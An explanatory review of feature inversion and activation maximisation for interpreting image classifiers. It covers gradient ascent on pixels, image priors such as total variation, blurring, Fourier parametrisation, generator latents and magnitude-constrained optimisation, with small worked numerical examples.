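# Feature inversion: recovering what the intermediate layers of a deep network encode

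## Layers, representations and three questions about them

Feature inversion is a technique for studying deep neural networks. It takes the activations, or numbers, that an intermediate layer computes for some input and produces an input, or a picture in the same format, that corresponds to them. Most of the research concerns networks that classify images, because people can look at an image but can't make sense of a list of several thousand activations. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes the same point about single neurons near a network's output, which are abstract and can't be looked at.

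A closely related technique, activation maximisation, synthesises the input that most strongly activates some part of a network. Erhan and colleagues applied it in 2009 to deep networks trained without labels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to a classifier for ImageNet, a benchmark of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, inverted the layers of a similar classifier. Both techniques remain in use. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies them side by side to pathology networks that classify images of tissue.

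### A network as a chain of functions

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns one number per class. In between it applies a sequence of fairly simple functions, each to the output of the one before. If $x$ is the image and $g_l$ is the function that layer $l$ applies, then

$$f^0(x) = x, \qquad f^l(x) = g_l\big(f^{l-1}(x)\big).$$

The array $f^l(x)$ is the *representation*, or *code*, of $x$ at layer $l$. The symbol follows *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2018). Training sets the weights inside each $g_l$, and explaining the network does not change them.

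Suppose a small classifier sorts colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into cats, dogs and trucks.

| Code | Operation that produces it | Shape | Count of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | none (the picture itself) | 32 × 32 pixels, 3 colours | 3,072 |
| $f^1(x)$ | convolution with 16 filters, pooling | 16 channels of 16 × 16 | 4,096 |
| $f^2(x)$ | convolution with 32 filters, pooling | 32 channels of 8 × 8 | 2,048 |
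| $f^3(x)$ | fully connected layer | 64 neurons | 64 |
| $f^4(x)$ | fully connected layer | 3 class scores | 3 |

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a *filter*, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. A further step, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Each filter produces one map, called a *channel*. A *neuron* is a single entry of the code, which in a convolutional layer means one channel at one position. Pooling shrinks each map, here by keeping only the largest value in every 2-by-2 block. In a *fully connected layer*, each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer, so it has no position in the image. A *unit* is the neuron, channel or chosen direction (a weighted combination of neurons) under study in a layer.

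The last layer's outputs are the *class scores*, one unbounded number $S_c$ for each class $c$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{k} \exp S_k}.$$

Scores of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck give probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. If the dog and truck scores each drop by 2, the cat probability rises to 0.976 even though the cat score stays the same. Simonyan and colleagues used scores instead of probabilities because an image can gain probability for one class merely by losing evidence for the others.

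Larger classifiers follow the same plan. AlexNet, an eight-layer network used throughout this literature, has 256 channels of 6 by 6 in pool5, the last pooling layer before its fully connected layers. Neurons in deeper layers also depend on larger regions of the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) report in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* that a neuron in AlexNet's first layer depends on a square 11 pixels wide, and one in pool5 on a square 195 pixels wide. The fully connected layers then mix all positions, so inversions from them do not recover an object's location accurately. Du and colleagues stop at pool5 for this reason.

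*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a *token*. It also adds a class token, whose final state is used to classify the image. The code at each layer is therefore a list of token vectors instead of a stack of maps. Self-attention layers combine information from all tokens, whereas a convolutional filter combines only neighbouring values.

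### The gradient with respect to the pixels

Let $a(x)$ be any single number that the network computes from the image: the activation of a neuron, the mean of a channel over its positions, a class score. The gradient $\partial a/\partial x$ is an array of the same shape as the image. Each entry gives the rate at which $a$ changes when one pixel value rises slightly and the others stay put. Backpropagation finds all the entries in one backward sweep, using the chain rule. For an $a$ that depends on layer $l$,

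$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial a}{\partial f^{l}}\,\frac{\partial f^{l}}{\partial f^{l-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial f^{1}}{\partial x}.$$

The sweep begins at the chosen unit. If the unit is a neuron, the leftmost factor is 1 at that neuron's position and 0 everywhere else. Each type of layer has its own rule for passing the derivative back, which Simonyan and colleagues write out. A convolution sends the derivative back through a flipped copy of its filter. A ReLU passes it back only where the ReLU's input was positive, and max-pooling assigns it to the position that held the maximum.

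Training runs the same sweep to get derivatives for the weights, and then adjusts the weights. In feature inversion and activation maximisation the weights stay fixed and the pixels move:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The altered picture goes forward through the network, a new sweep gives a new gradient, and the loop repeats, often for several hundred steps. To make a quantity smaller, such as the mismatch between two codes, one subtracts the gradient instead.

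A two-pixel image illustrates this. Suppose the network computes $h = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$ and then $a = 3h$. For the image (0.6, 0.2), $h$ is 0.4 and $a$ is 1.2. Working backwards, $a$ changes by 3 per unit of $h$, and $h$ changes by +1 per unit of $x_1$ and by −1 per unit of $x_2$, so the gradient is (3, −3). A step with $\eta = 0.05$ moves the image to (0.75, 0.05) and raises $a$ to 2.1. The result depends on the starting image, because at (0.2, 0.6) the ReLU is off, the gradient is (0, 0), and the image doesn't change.

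The gradient is (3, −3) for every image in which $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$. It measures sensitivity and does not estimate the image itself. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (Shu, 2026) bases a method on this distinction, adding calibrated corrections to the backward signal to make it an estimate of what the earlier layers held.

### Three questions

A researcher can use a code and a gradient to ask what most excites a given unit, what information a given layer retains about a given image, or which parts of that image carry the retained information. A good answer to one of these questions can be a poor answer to another.

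The question of what activates a unit most strongly is about the network in general, not a particular photograph. Activation maximisation answers it with a synthetic image, such as the pattern that most strongly activates one of the 32 channels in $f^2$. Du and colleagues call this *model-level* interpretation, which seeks a prototype in the input domain for the concept that a neuron or group of neurons has learned. An *instance-level* explanation describes what the network does with one particular input, and both of the remaining questions are of this kind. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) uses "global" and "local" for much the same contrast. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) draws a similar distinction between feature visualisation, which generates examples of what a part of the network responds to, and attribution, which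 studies what part of an example is responsible for a response.

To find out what a layer keeps of an image, one can try to reconstruct the image from its code. The difficulty is that the code does not determine the image. A *preimage* of a code is any input that the layer maps to it, and there are usually many. In the two-pixel network the code $h = 0.4$ belongs to (0.6, 0.2), to (0.9, 0.5) and to every other pair with the same difference; the code 0 belongs to every image in which $x_1$ is no larger than $x_2$. In the small classifier, 3,072 pixel values shrink to 64 numbers by the third layer, and a continuous function cannot do that without sending different inputs to the same place. *Readout Representation* (2025) accordingly defines the result of feature inversion as a set,

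$$\pi(h) = \arg\min_x \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), h\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the code of $x$ lies from the target code $h$. When some input matches the target exactly, this set consists of the preimages. When none does, as can happen if someone has edited the code, the set holds the inputs that come closest.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on the claim being made. Mahendran and Vedaldi used it to study what a layer discards. They produced five visibly different reconstructions of one photograph from the 1,000 numbers that AlexNet computes just before the softmax, all practically equivalent at that layer, and took the differences among such reconstructions to show what the layer discards. Shu objects that the search's starting point, regularisation and path determine which preimage it finds, so a match with the target code does not by itself tie the result to the image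 that produced the code. This is a reason not to read much into a single reconstruction, but a much weaker objection to comparing several.

Even a perfect reconstruction would leave open where in the original photograph the retained information sits. For that the usual form of answer is a *saliency map*, an array with one score per pixel that ranks the pixels of a given image by their relevance to some quantity. Simonyan and colleagues computed one for a class score $S_c$ from a single backward sweep. They took the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel and, for colour images, the largest of the three colour values:

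$$M_{ij} = \max_{k} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|,$$

where $k$ runs over the colours. The two-pixel network with $a$ as its score has the map (3, 3): both pixels matter equally, although brightening one raises the score and brightening the other lowers it. Masks, which weight each pixel by how much of it to keep, give a saliency map by another route.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) defines feature attribution as identifying which parts of the input were most responsible for a prediction. A saliency map for a class score does this, but it doesn't show everything a layer retains. In a photo of a cat, for example, an early layer can retain the colour of the wall behind the cat in full detail even though the cat score hardly depends on it.

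Feature inversion shares the word "inversion" and much of its mathematics with the privacy attacks that Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) survey in *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses*. Those attacks try to recover a network's training data, whereas feature inversion starts from the code of a particular input.

### Why the search needs an image prior

Gradient ascent on the two-pixel network never finishes, because the activation keeps growing as $x_1$ rises and $x_2$ falls, and the objective does not limit either value. With full-sized networks, Olah and colleagues found that an unconstrained search also produces noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns to which the network responds strongly. They do not claim to fully understand why, but part of the cause seems to be that pooling and convolutions that skip positions create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which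 the search adds to the image at every step.

Such pictures reveal something about the network, only not about its behaviour on photographs. Training constrains a classifier on natural images and leaves it, in the word that Mahendran and Vedaldi use, "unspecified" elsewhere. Inversion has a second need for outside help, because a classifier discards low-level detail that does not bear on the class, and a reconstruction has to fill that detail in from somewhere. An *image prior* meets both needs. It is a penalty, a way of parametrising the image, or a generative model that steers the search towards natural-looking pictures. As a penalty $R(x)$ it enters the objective directly:

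$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \ell\big(f^l(x)\big) + \lambda R(x).$$

For inversion, $\ell$ is the distance between the code of $x$ and the target code. For activation maximisation, it is the negative activation. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior.

The best-known penalty is *total variation*, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For a grey image with entries $x_{i,j}$, Mahendran and Vedaldi use

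$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \Big( (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 \Big)^{\beta/2},$$

with $\beta = 1$ for the standard version. Take a patch with 1 and 4 in its top row and 5 and 5 in its bottom row, and count any difference that would reach past the edge as zero. The top-left pixel differs by 3 from its right neighbour and by 4 from the one below, which contributes $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$. The top-right pixel differs by 1 from the one below and contributes 1. The bottom row contributes nothing, so the total is 6. A uniform patch scores 0, and a small checkerboard with 0 and 5 above 5 and 0 scores about 17.1.

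The exponent $\beta$ changes which images receive a low penalty. If pixel values along a row rise from 0 to 6, the penalty under $\beta = 1$ is 6 whether the rise happens in one jump or in two jumps of 3. Under $\beta = 2$, the penalty is 36 for the single jump and 18 for the two smaller ones, so gradual changes are penalized less. Mahendran and Vedaldi found isolated spikes in their reconstructions with $\beta = 1$. Setting $\beta = 2$ removed the spikes but left the image looking washed out, because the penalty also applies to real edges.

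Any such penalty also affects the answer. With total variation ($\beta = 2$) added to the two-pixel problem, the quantity to maximise becomes $3d - \lambda d^2$, where $d = x_1 - x_2$. The search now stops at $d = 3/(2\lambda)$, which gives a contrast of 1.5 when $\lambda = 1$ and 0.15 when $\lambda = 10$. A viewer can't tell from the image alone that the network set the direction of the contrast and the penalty set its size.

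Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, generalize the compromise and test their method on the vision model DINOv3. They look for a probability distribution over images instead of a single image. They choose the distribution closest to that of natural images, $p(x)$, among those whose average activation $s(x)$ reaches a chosen level. The solution is proportional to $p(x)\exp(\beta s(x))$, where $\beta$ is now the weight on the activation. At $\beta = 0$, this gives ordinary photographs unrelated to the unit. Increasing $\beta$ favors strong activation over resemblance to a photograph.

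## How to synthesise the input that most excites a unit

Activation maximisation shows what excites a unit by building an image from scratch. The survey by Du and colleagues states the problem as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; f_l(x) - R(x).$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the scalar activation of one unit in layer $l$, $f^l(x)$ is the whole code of that layer, and $R(x)$ is a penalty that serves as an image prior.

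Neuroscientists look for a living neuron's preferred stimulus by showing people many pictures and recording the neuron's response, as Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) note in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. A researcher can similarly search a dataset for the images that most activate a unit in an artificial network. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) pointed out that the researcher must then decide how many of these images to keep and work out what they have in common, and that often only part of each image contributes to the activation. They proposed searching over all possible images instead, and named the technique activation maximisation.

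A dataset search can also miss some of the features a unit responds to. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, studied a channel in the last convolutional layer of a network almost identical to AlexNet. The nine training images that excited it most showed dog faces and no flowers. When they pointed a webcam at a flowered blanket, the channel responded to the flowers too, and the synthesised images partly show this response.

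### The loop

The procedure adds a prior and a stopping rule to the gradient ascent of the previous section:

1. Choose a unit and a starting image, such as random noise.
2. Compute the gradient $\partial f_l/\partial x$ and add a small multiple of it to the image.
3. Apply the prior, either by subtracting the gradient of $R$ or by adjusting the image directly.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the activation levels off or after a fixed number of rounds.

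In the first version, Erhan and colleagues drew each starting pixel uniformly between 0 and 1. As a prior, they searched only among images $x$ with a fixed norm $\|x\| = \rho$, where $\|x\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values. After every step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training examples.

They tried this on two kinds of network, trained without labels on 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. For each unit they ran the search from nine random starts, and most led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels and could have had many separate peaks. They also fed each finished pattern to the other units and found that it mostly excited the unit it came from. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, the search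 no longer settled on one pattern. They suspected the method had worked so well because the smaller images were simple. ImageNet photographs are much larger and more varied than the images in either dataset.

Simonyan and colleagues nevertheless got recognisable pictures from an ImageNet classifier by maximising

$$S_c(x) - \lambda \|x\|_2^2 .$$

Simonyan and colleagues knew in advance which neuron to maximise, because a supervised network has one labelled output per class. Earlier work on an unsupervised network had needed a separate set of annotated images to find the neuron for a class. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros and added the mean training image to the result, since the network took mean-subtracted images as input. Each resulting image tends to combine several aspects of a class's appearance.

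### An example with two pixels

Suppose a unit computes $a = 3x_1 + 4x_2$. Its gradient is (3, 4) for every image. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the search reaches (0.3, 0.4) after one step and (30, 40) after a hundred, where the activation is 250. After a thousand steps the activation is 2,500, and it keeps growing without limit.

Subtracting the penalty $R(x) = 0.5\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ changes the gradient of the whole objective to $(3 - x_1,\; 4 - x_2)$, which is zero only at (3, 4). The activation there is 9 + 16 = 25 and the penalty is 12.5. With the same step size, each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to (3, 4), so the activation reaches 16.3 after ten steps and 24.9 after fifty.

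If the norm has to equal 1 instead, as in the original method, the answer is (0.6, 0.8), with an activation of 5. The two answers differ in contrast but show the same pattern, the unit's own weights. As Erhan and colleagues note, this holds for any first-layer unit, because its activation before the nonlinearity is a linear function of the input. In deeper layers, a norm penalty can change the pattern as well as the contrast. Most of the other priors can change the pattern even in this small example.

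### Choosing the target

If the target is one neuron in a convolutional layer, the gradient is zero outside the region of the image that affects the neuron, so optimisation produces a single small patch. A channel objective sums the same filter's responses at every position, which tends to fill the image with repetitions of a pattern. Olah and colleagues used channel objectives for most of the images in *Feature Visualization*. They also describe the objective known from the program DeepDream, which sums the squares of all the activations in a layer.

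A vision transformer has no channels in the convolutional sense. As a close equivalent, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) takes one entry of the token vectors and combines its values across all tokens.

To synthesise an input for a class, one can maximise either the class's score or its softmax probability. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the score because a probability can rise when other classes are suppressed, and their pictures were less clear when they tried the probability. Olah and colleagues also got better pictures from scores, but they suggest a second explanation, that the softmax makes the search harder. The formula gives some reason to think so, since the derivative of $P_c$ with respect to its own score is $P_c(1 - P_c)$. With 1,000 classes about equally likely at the start, that is roughly 0.001, so the first steps are tiny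 unless the step size compensates. However, Olah and colleagues also tried a standard remedy for this difficulty, rewriting the objective with a logarithm, and it did no better than raw probabilities, which counts a little against the second explanation.

### Starting point, step size and number of steps

The image a search produces depends on its starting point. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune started from the ImageNet mean image plus a little Gaussian noise, and noted that the result depends on the random draw. Yosinski and colleagues used this dependence by running the search several times per unit and treating the variation among the results as information about what the unit ignores. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune started from mean images to steer the search towards different kinds of input.

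A larger step size mostly makes the search faster but less stable. In the penalised two-pixel example, a step size of 1 reaches (3, 4) in one step. At 2, the search alternates between (0, 0) and (6, 8) forever, and above 2 it diverges. Real networks have no such simple threshold, though Erhan and colleagues found that one step size suited all the units in a layer. Tuning the step size doesn't remove the high-frequency noise that an unconstrained search produces. Many later researchers use an optimiser such as Adam, which adapts the step for each coordinate separately.

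Published runs vary in length. Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps, and Zhu and Cangelosi took 1,000. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune divided theirs into five phases. In the fourth, they updated only the centre of the image for 30 steps, so that the search would sharpen one object instead of adding duplicated fragments around it. Olah and colleagues report that ordinary gradient descent seems to keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially. A finished picture therefore often shows only where someone stopped the search, and may be well short of the true maximum.

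### Norm penalties, blurring and clipping

The prior has more influence on the picture than any of these settings. Yosinski and colleagues apply it as an operation $r$ that makes the image slightly more regular after each step:

$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f_l}{\partial x}\right).$$

This is more flexible than a penalty, because some useful operations do not correspond to the gradient of any function $R$.

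The simplest of their four operations, decay, multiplies every pixel by $1 - \theta$, which stops a few extreme values from dominating. In the two-pixel example, with $\theta = 0.1$ and a step size of 0.1, the search settles at (2.7, 3.6). Doubling the step size doubles that result to (5.4, 7.2). When decay is applied this way, the strength of the prior depends on both $\theta$ and the step size, so a paper that reports only $\theta$ does not fully specify it.

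Their second operation is a Gaussian blur, which weakens fine detail but barely changes broad shapes. For example, a two-pixel blur that mixes 90% of each pixel's value with 10% of its neighbour's turns (3, 4) into (3.1, 3.9), which keeps the sum at 7 and shrinks the difference by a fifth. Total variation penalties have a similar effect.

The other two operations clear the background by setting unimportant pixels to zero. One removes pixels with small values, and the other removes pixels that contribute little to the activation. Measuring each contribution exactly would take one forward pass per pixel, or more than 51,000 passes for an image 227 pixels wide. The second operation instead approximates the contribution by multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient, summing over the three colours and taking the absolute value. This approximation is exact for the linear unit at (3, 4), where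 the two pixels contribute 9 and 16.

Yosinski et al. (2015) tried 300 random combinations of settings to find ones that work well together, and kept four. Their preferred combination used very weak decay (0.0001), a blur of width 1 every four steps and no clipping. For a gorilla neuron, some of the four combinations gave dense pictures and others gave sparse outlines, and the amount of fine detail also varied. The network and the neuron were the same each time, so these differences in style came from the prior.

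They also tentatively explain why fine detail dominates. In the first layer, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, while the five with the highest averaged 5.4. To combine the two kinds of signal, the second layer may need larger weights on the weaker, high-frequency one. Those weights would then multiply the gradient on its way back to the pixels and exaggerate the fine detail. The checkerboard patterns that Olah and colleagues found in the gradient may also contribute.

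Blurring takes little computation and needs no training data, but it weakens real edges along with the noise. Olah and colleagues explain that blurring acts as a penalty that increases with spatial frequency, whether the detail comes from an edge or from noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths within regions but preserves the boundaries between them, does slightly better.

### Random shifts and the Fourier basis

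Another way to suppress noise is to require that the picture still excite the unit after small random changes. At each step the search shifts, scales or rotates the image by a random amount before computing the gradient. In effect it maximises the average activation over the transformations $\tau$:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[f_l(\tau(x))\big].$$

Noise tends to fail this test because its effect depends on exact alignment with the unit's weights. A unit with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) on a row of four pixels has an activation of 4 when the pixel values match the weights. Shifting the row by one pixel, with the last value wrapping round to the front, changes the activation to −4, so the average is 0. For a unit with the coarser weights (1, 1, −1, −1), the matching row gives 4 and the same shift gives 0, so the average is 2.

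Olah and colleagues pad the image by 16 pixels, shift it by up to 16, scale it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop off the padding. They find that even small transformations are very effective. But if a unit depends on exact alignment, the picture will understate that dependence.

They combine this with a change of coordinates. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, so the search can adjust the coefficients $z$ of the waves and compute the image from them:

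$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z).$$

Natural images have much more energy in broad, low-frequency waves than in fine ones. The method rescales the coefficients so that all frequencies have equal energy, which slows movement in the high-frequency directions. Because red, green and blue values are correlated in photographs, the method also searches in uncorrelated colour coordinates.

With two pixels, the only waves are a common level $s$ and a difference $d$. Write $x_1 = s + \kappa d$ and $x_2 = s - \kappa d$, where a small $\kappa$ slows movement in the difference. For $a = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, the gradient is 7 with respect to $s$ and $-\kappa$ with respect to $d$. A gradient step therefore changes $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the ratio $(7 - \kappa^2) : (7 + \kappa^2)$. With $\kappa = 1$ this is 6 : 8, the same direction as in pixel space. With $\kappa = 0.5$ it is 6.75 : 7.25, so the picture begins almost uniform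 and the difference develops later. The penalised optimum is still (3, 4), because $s$ and $d$ can still produce every image and the objective hasn't changed.

It isn't obvious that the Fourier basis is a prior. A deep network has many local maxima, so a different optimisation path can produce a different image. Olah and colleagues see evidence on both sides. Ordinary descent keeps improving, which suggests it may only be slower, but the Fourier basis still seems to reduce fine patterns when all other priors are off. They judge that the Fourier basis gives much better results and gives them faster, though they say a fair comparison is difficult because each method needs its own settings.

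Zhu and Cangelosi use the same combination of random transformations and Fourier coefficients on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Each round draws a transformation $\tau$, computes $x_i = \tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z_i))$ and updates

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + \eta\,\nabla_{z_i} f_l(x_i).$$

The last step converts $z$ back to an image without a transformation.

### Searching a generator's latent space

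The priors so far use simple rules about what images look like. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced the rules with an image generator, a second network $G$ that turns a vector of numbers, called a *latent code*, into a realistic image. The search changes the latent code $v$ and leaves both networks fixed:

$$v^* = \arg\max_v \; f_l\big(G(v)\big) - R(v), \qquad x^* = G(v^*).$$

The backward pass runs from the unit to the pixels, then through the generator $G$ to $v$. The search can only find images that $G$ can produce, so most of the noise disappears. This method gave easily interpretable images for the output neurons of CaffeNet, another ImageNet classifier. Olah and colleagues say that learned priors produce the most photorealistic images of any kind of prior. They add that a prior this strong makes the softmax probability a sensible target again.

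They also warn that it can be hard to tell which parts of such a picture came from the network under study and which from the generator. This can happen even when the activation is high. Suppose the generator is $G(v) = (v, v)$, which can only draw two equal pixels. With the same norm penalty as before, the objective is $7v - v^2$, and the search settles on (3.5, 3.5). The activation is 24.5, just below the true optimum of 25, and the picture looks perfectly regular, but it wrongly suggests that the unit weights both pixels equally.

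### Fixed magnitudes and free phases

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, sought natural-looking pictures without a generator. They argued that reliance on tricks, and the difficulty of scaling to deeper networks, had limited the use of earlier methods. Their method, MACO, splits each Fourier coefficient into a magnitude $r$, which is the strength of the wave, and a phase $\varphi$, which determines where its crests fall. It fixes the magnitudes at values from natural images and searches over the phases only:

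$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; f_l\Big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big)\Big).$$

With two pixels, the phases reduce to plus and minus signs. If natural images have a sum of size 8 and a difference of size 2, the only candidates are (5, 3), (3, 5) and their negatives. The unit with weights (3, 4) gives 27 for (5, 3) and 29 for (3, 5), so the search picks (3, 5). The search can change which pixel is brighter, but the sizes of the sum and difference stay fixed at their natural-image values. The picture therefore can't grow without limit or fill up with fine noise, and no penalty strength needs tuning. In larger images the phases are continuous angles, and gradient ascent works on them as usual.

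Leaving phase free is reasonable because Oppenheim and Lim showed that it matters more than magnitude for how people perceive natural images. In an experiment in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models* (2024), the better-performing networks also relied more on phase, and transformers seemed to rely on it more than convolutional networks did.

Fel and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, both on a benchmark they designed and by visual inspection, and they released pictures for every ImageNet class. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares their method side by side with the older Fourier method for the white shark class. Their claim that the constraint keeps pictures in the space of natural images is too strong, because natural magnitudes with random phases give a cloudy texture that doesn't look like a photograph. The constraint is also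 the same for every unit, so if a unit responds best to a fine, regular grating, the search can't give the grating more energy than the fixed magnitude at its frequency allows.

Another weakness is that MACO tends to repeat the same pattern across the image, as Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) noticed in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*. The random transformations probably contribute, because MACO crops the image at each step, on average to about a quarter of it, so the search favours images in which every part excites the unit by itself.

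### From edges to parts to objects

Yosinski and colleagues made pictures for units in all eight layers of their network. The first layers showed edges and corners, and later ones showed wheels, eyes, faces and bottles. The pictures for a given unit also varied more from run to run in deeper layers, with a large jump at the first fully connected layer. They took this as a sign that deeper units tolerate more variation in their input. The survey by Du and colleagues describes the same progression, from corners and textures in the lower layers to object parts such as faces and legs in the middle and whole objects or scenes near the top.

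Some of this follows from the architecture. A neuron that depends on only an 11-by-11-pixel patch cannot have a wheel as its preferred input, whatever the training. But the architecture does not explain why the larger patterns are faces. One channel in the last convolutional layer came to respond to faces even though ImageNet has no class for them. Yosinski and colleagues confirmed this with real inputs, including human faces on a webcam and photographs of lions and a cat. That is much better evidence than a synthetic picture alone, especially because they hand-picked the examples in their main figure for variety and clarity. They also published one picture for every convolutional channel, so readers can check how typical those examples are.

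Zhu and Cangelosi found a similar order in MobileNet, a small convolutional network. Images synthesised for its early layers showed edges and stripes, those for the middle layers showed honeycombs, grids and spirals, and those for the late layers showed fur-like and eye-like textures. In the vision transformer, the first two layers produced dots, lines and stripes, and by the fifth the patterns were complex and spread across the whole image. The images for the class "ladybug" showed red and black spots in all four of their networks. MobileNet's contained several ladybugs, whereas the transformer's were more diffuse, without clear boundaries. These descriptions are the researchers' own interpretations, and the transformer results for intermediate layers cover only the first five.

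### Units found by sparse autoencoders

Recent work often applies activation maximisation to directions in a layer instead of single neurons. One way to find these directions is with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to convert a layer's code into a list of numbers, most of them at or near zero for any given image, and to rebuild the code from that list. Each number in the list then serves as a unit.

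Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained one on the 512 numbers that ResNet-18, a convolutional network, computes just before its class scores. The network had learned to sort photographs into ten classes. To find the entries that matter for a class, Flovik averaged the new numbers over its images and took the largest in absolute value. The image for entry $l$ then comes from maximising

$$\phi_l(x) - \lambda_{L2}\|x\|_2^2 - \lambda_{TV}\,TV(x),$$

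where $\phi_l(x)$ is the entry's value and $TV$ is total variation. The encoder is linear, so $\phi_l$ is just a weighted sum of the 512 activations plus a constant, and the gradient passes through it like any other layer.

The search starts from noise. At every step it pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 8 pixels, scales and rotates it at random, and crops it to 224 by 224 pixels. For the main feature of the "golf ball" class, circular shapes emerged from the noise and then took on the dimpled texture of a golf ball. A feature's value can be negative as well as positive, and Flovik treats a strong value of either sign as meaningful. Maximising the value shows only what makes it strongly positive, so the same search would have to minimise it to show what makes it strongly negative.

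Yamauchi and colleagues use synthetic pictures as a step towards explanations in words. For a given photograph, they find the six units that contribute most to the classifier's prediction and run MACO for 512 steps to maximise the sum of their activations. They then check whether the classifier assigns the resulting picture to the class it had predicted for the photograph. The table gives the proportion of 1,000 ImageNet test images for which it did.

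| Classifier | Six original neurons | Six sparse autoencoder units |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-50 trained with DINO | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Vision transformer | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Vision transformer trained with DINO | 0.08 | 0.89 |

DINO is a method of training without labels. The autoencoder made the pictures far more successful for transformers and somewhat less so for convolutional networks. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute the difference to transformers mixing many features together in each neuron. Another possible explanation is that six autoencoder units carry a larger share of the evidence for a class than six original neurons do. The test measures only whether the picture gets the right class, so much other information about the photograph may be lost. For the first vision transformer, 99% of the pictures got the right class, but the cosine similarity between the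 class scores of the picture and those of the photograph rose from 0.11 to only 0.44 (1 would mean that the two sets of scores were proportional).

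## Why pictures of a unit's preferred input are coarse, and how to make them readable

A classifier can assign a synthesised picture to the right class even when a person can't tell what it shows. The picture may repeat one pattern many times, contain fine artefacts, include things that often appear with the unit's real target, or merge several kinds of stimulus. A single picture also leaves out whatever varies between inputs.

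### What each problem looks like

Repetition appears as fragments that don't form a whole, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* attributes this to the gradient, which excites an "ostrich" neuron more by both intensifying the ostriches already in the image and starting new ones. Channel objectives and random crops add to the repetition, as the previous section explained.

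Artefacts appear as fine grain and unnatural colours, often with a higher activation than any photograph produces. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) examines a model that predicts brain responses to images. An optimised picture activated the model's face-selective region roughly four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. The comparison used only one photograph, but it shows why a very high activation is poor evidence that a picture resembles what the unit normally responds to.

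Accompanying features are harder to spot because they look natural. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, give the example of a neuron that detects a bird's beak. Many training photographs of birds also contain grass, so grass can appear in the generated picture. The paper treats such features as irrelevant, which isn't always right. In plain activation maximisation, a feature with no effect on the unit gets no gradient. If grass appears, either it raises the activation, so the network does use it as evidence, or it came from the prior or the starting image.

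Merged stimuli appear as impossible mixtures of colours, parts and scales. Suppose that in a two-pixel image, a photograph of a red pepper is (1, 0) and one of a green pepper is (0, 1). A unit that computes $a = x_1 + x_2$ gives 1 for each photograph, but a search over all images of norm 1 finds (0.71, 0.71), which gives 1.41. This image shows a pepper that is half red and half green and resembles nothing in the data.

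A viewer can't tell from the picture that variation has been lost. Even a clear picture of a red pepper doesn't show that the unit also responds to green ones, or which part of a particular photograph the network relied on. Making several pictures per unit helps show the variety of inputs it responds to, but identifying the relevant part of a photograph requires an instance-level method.

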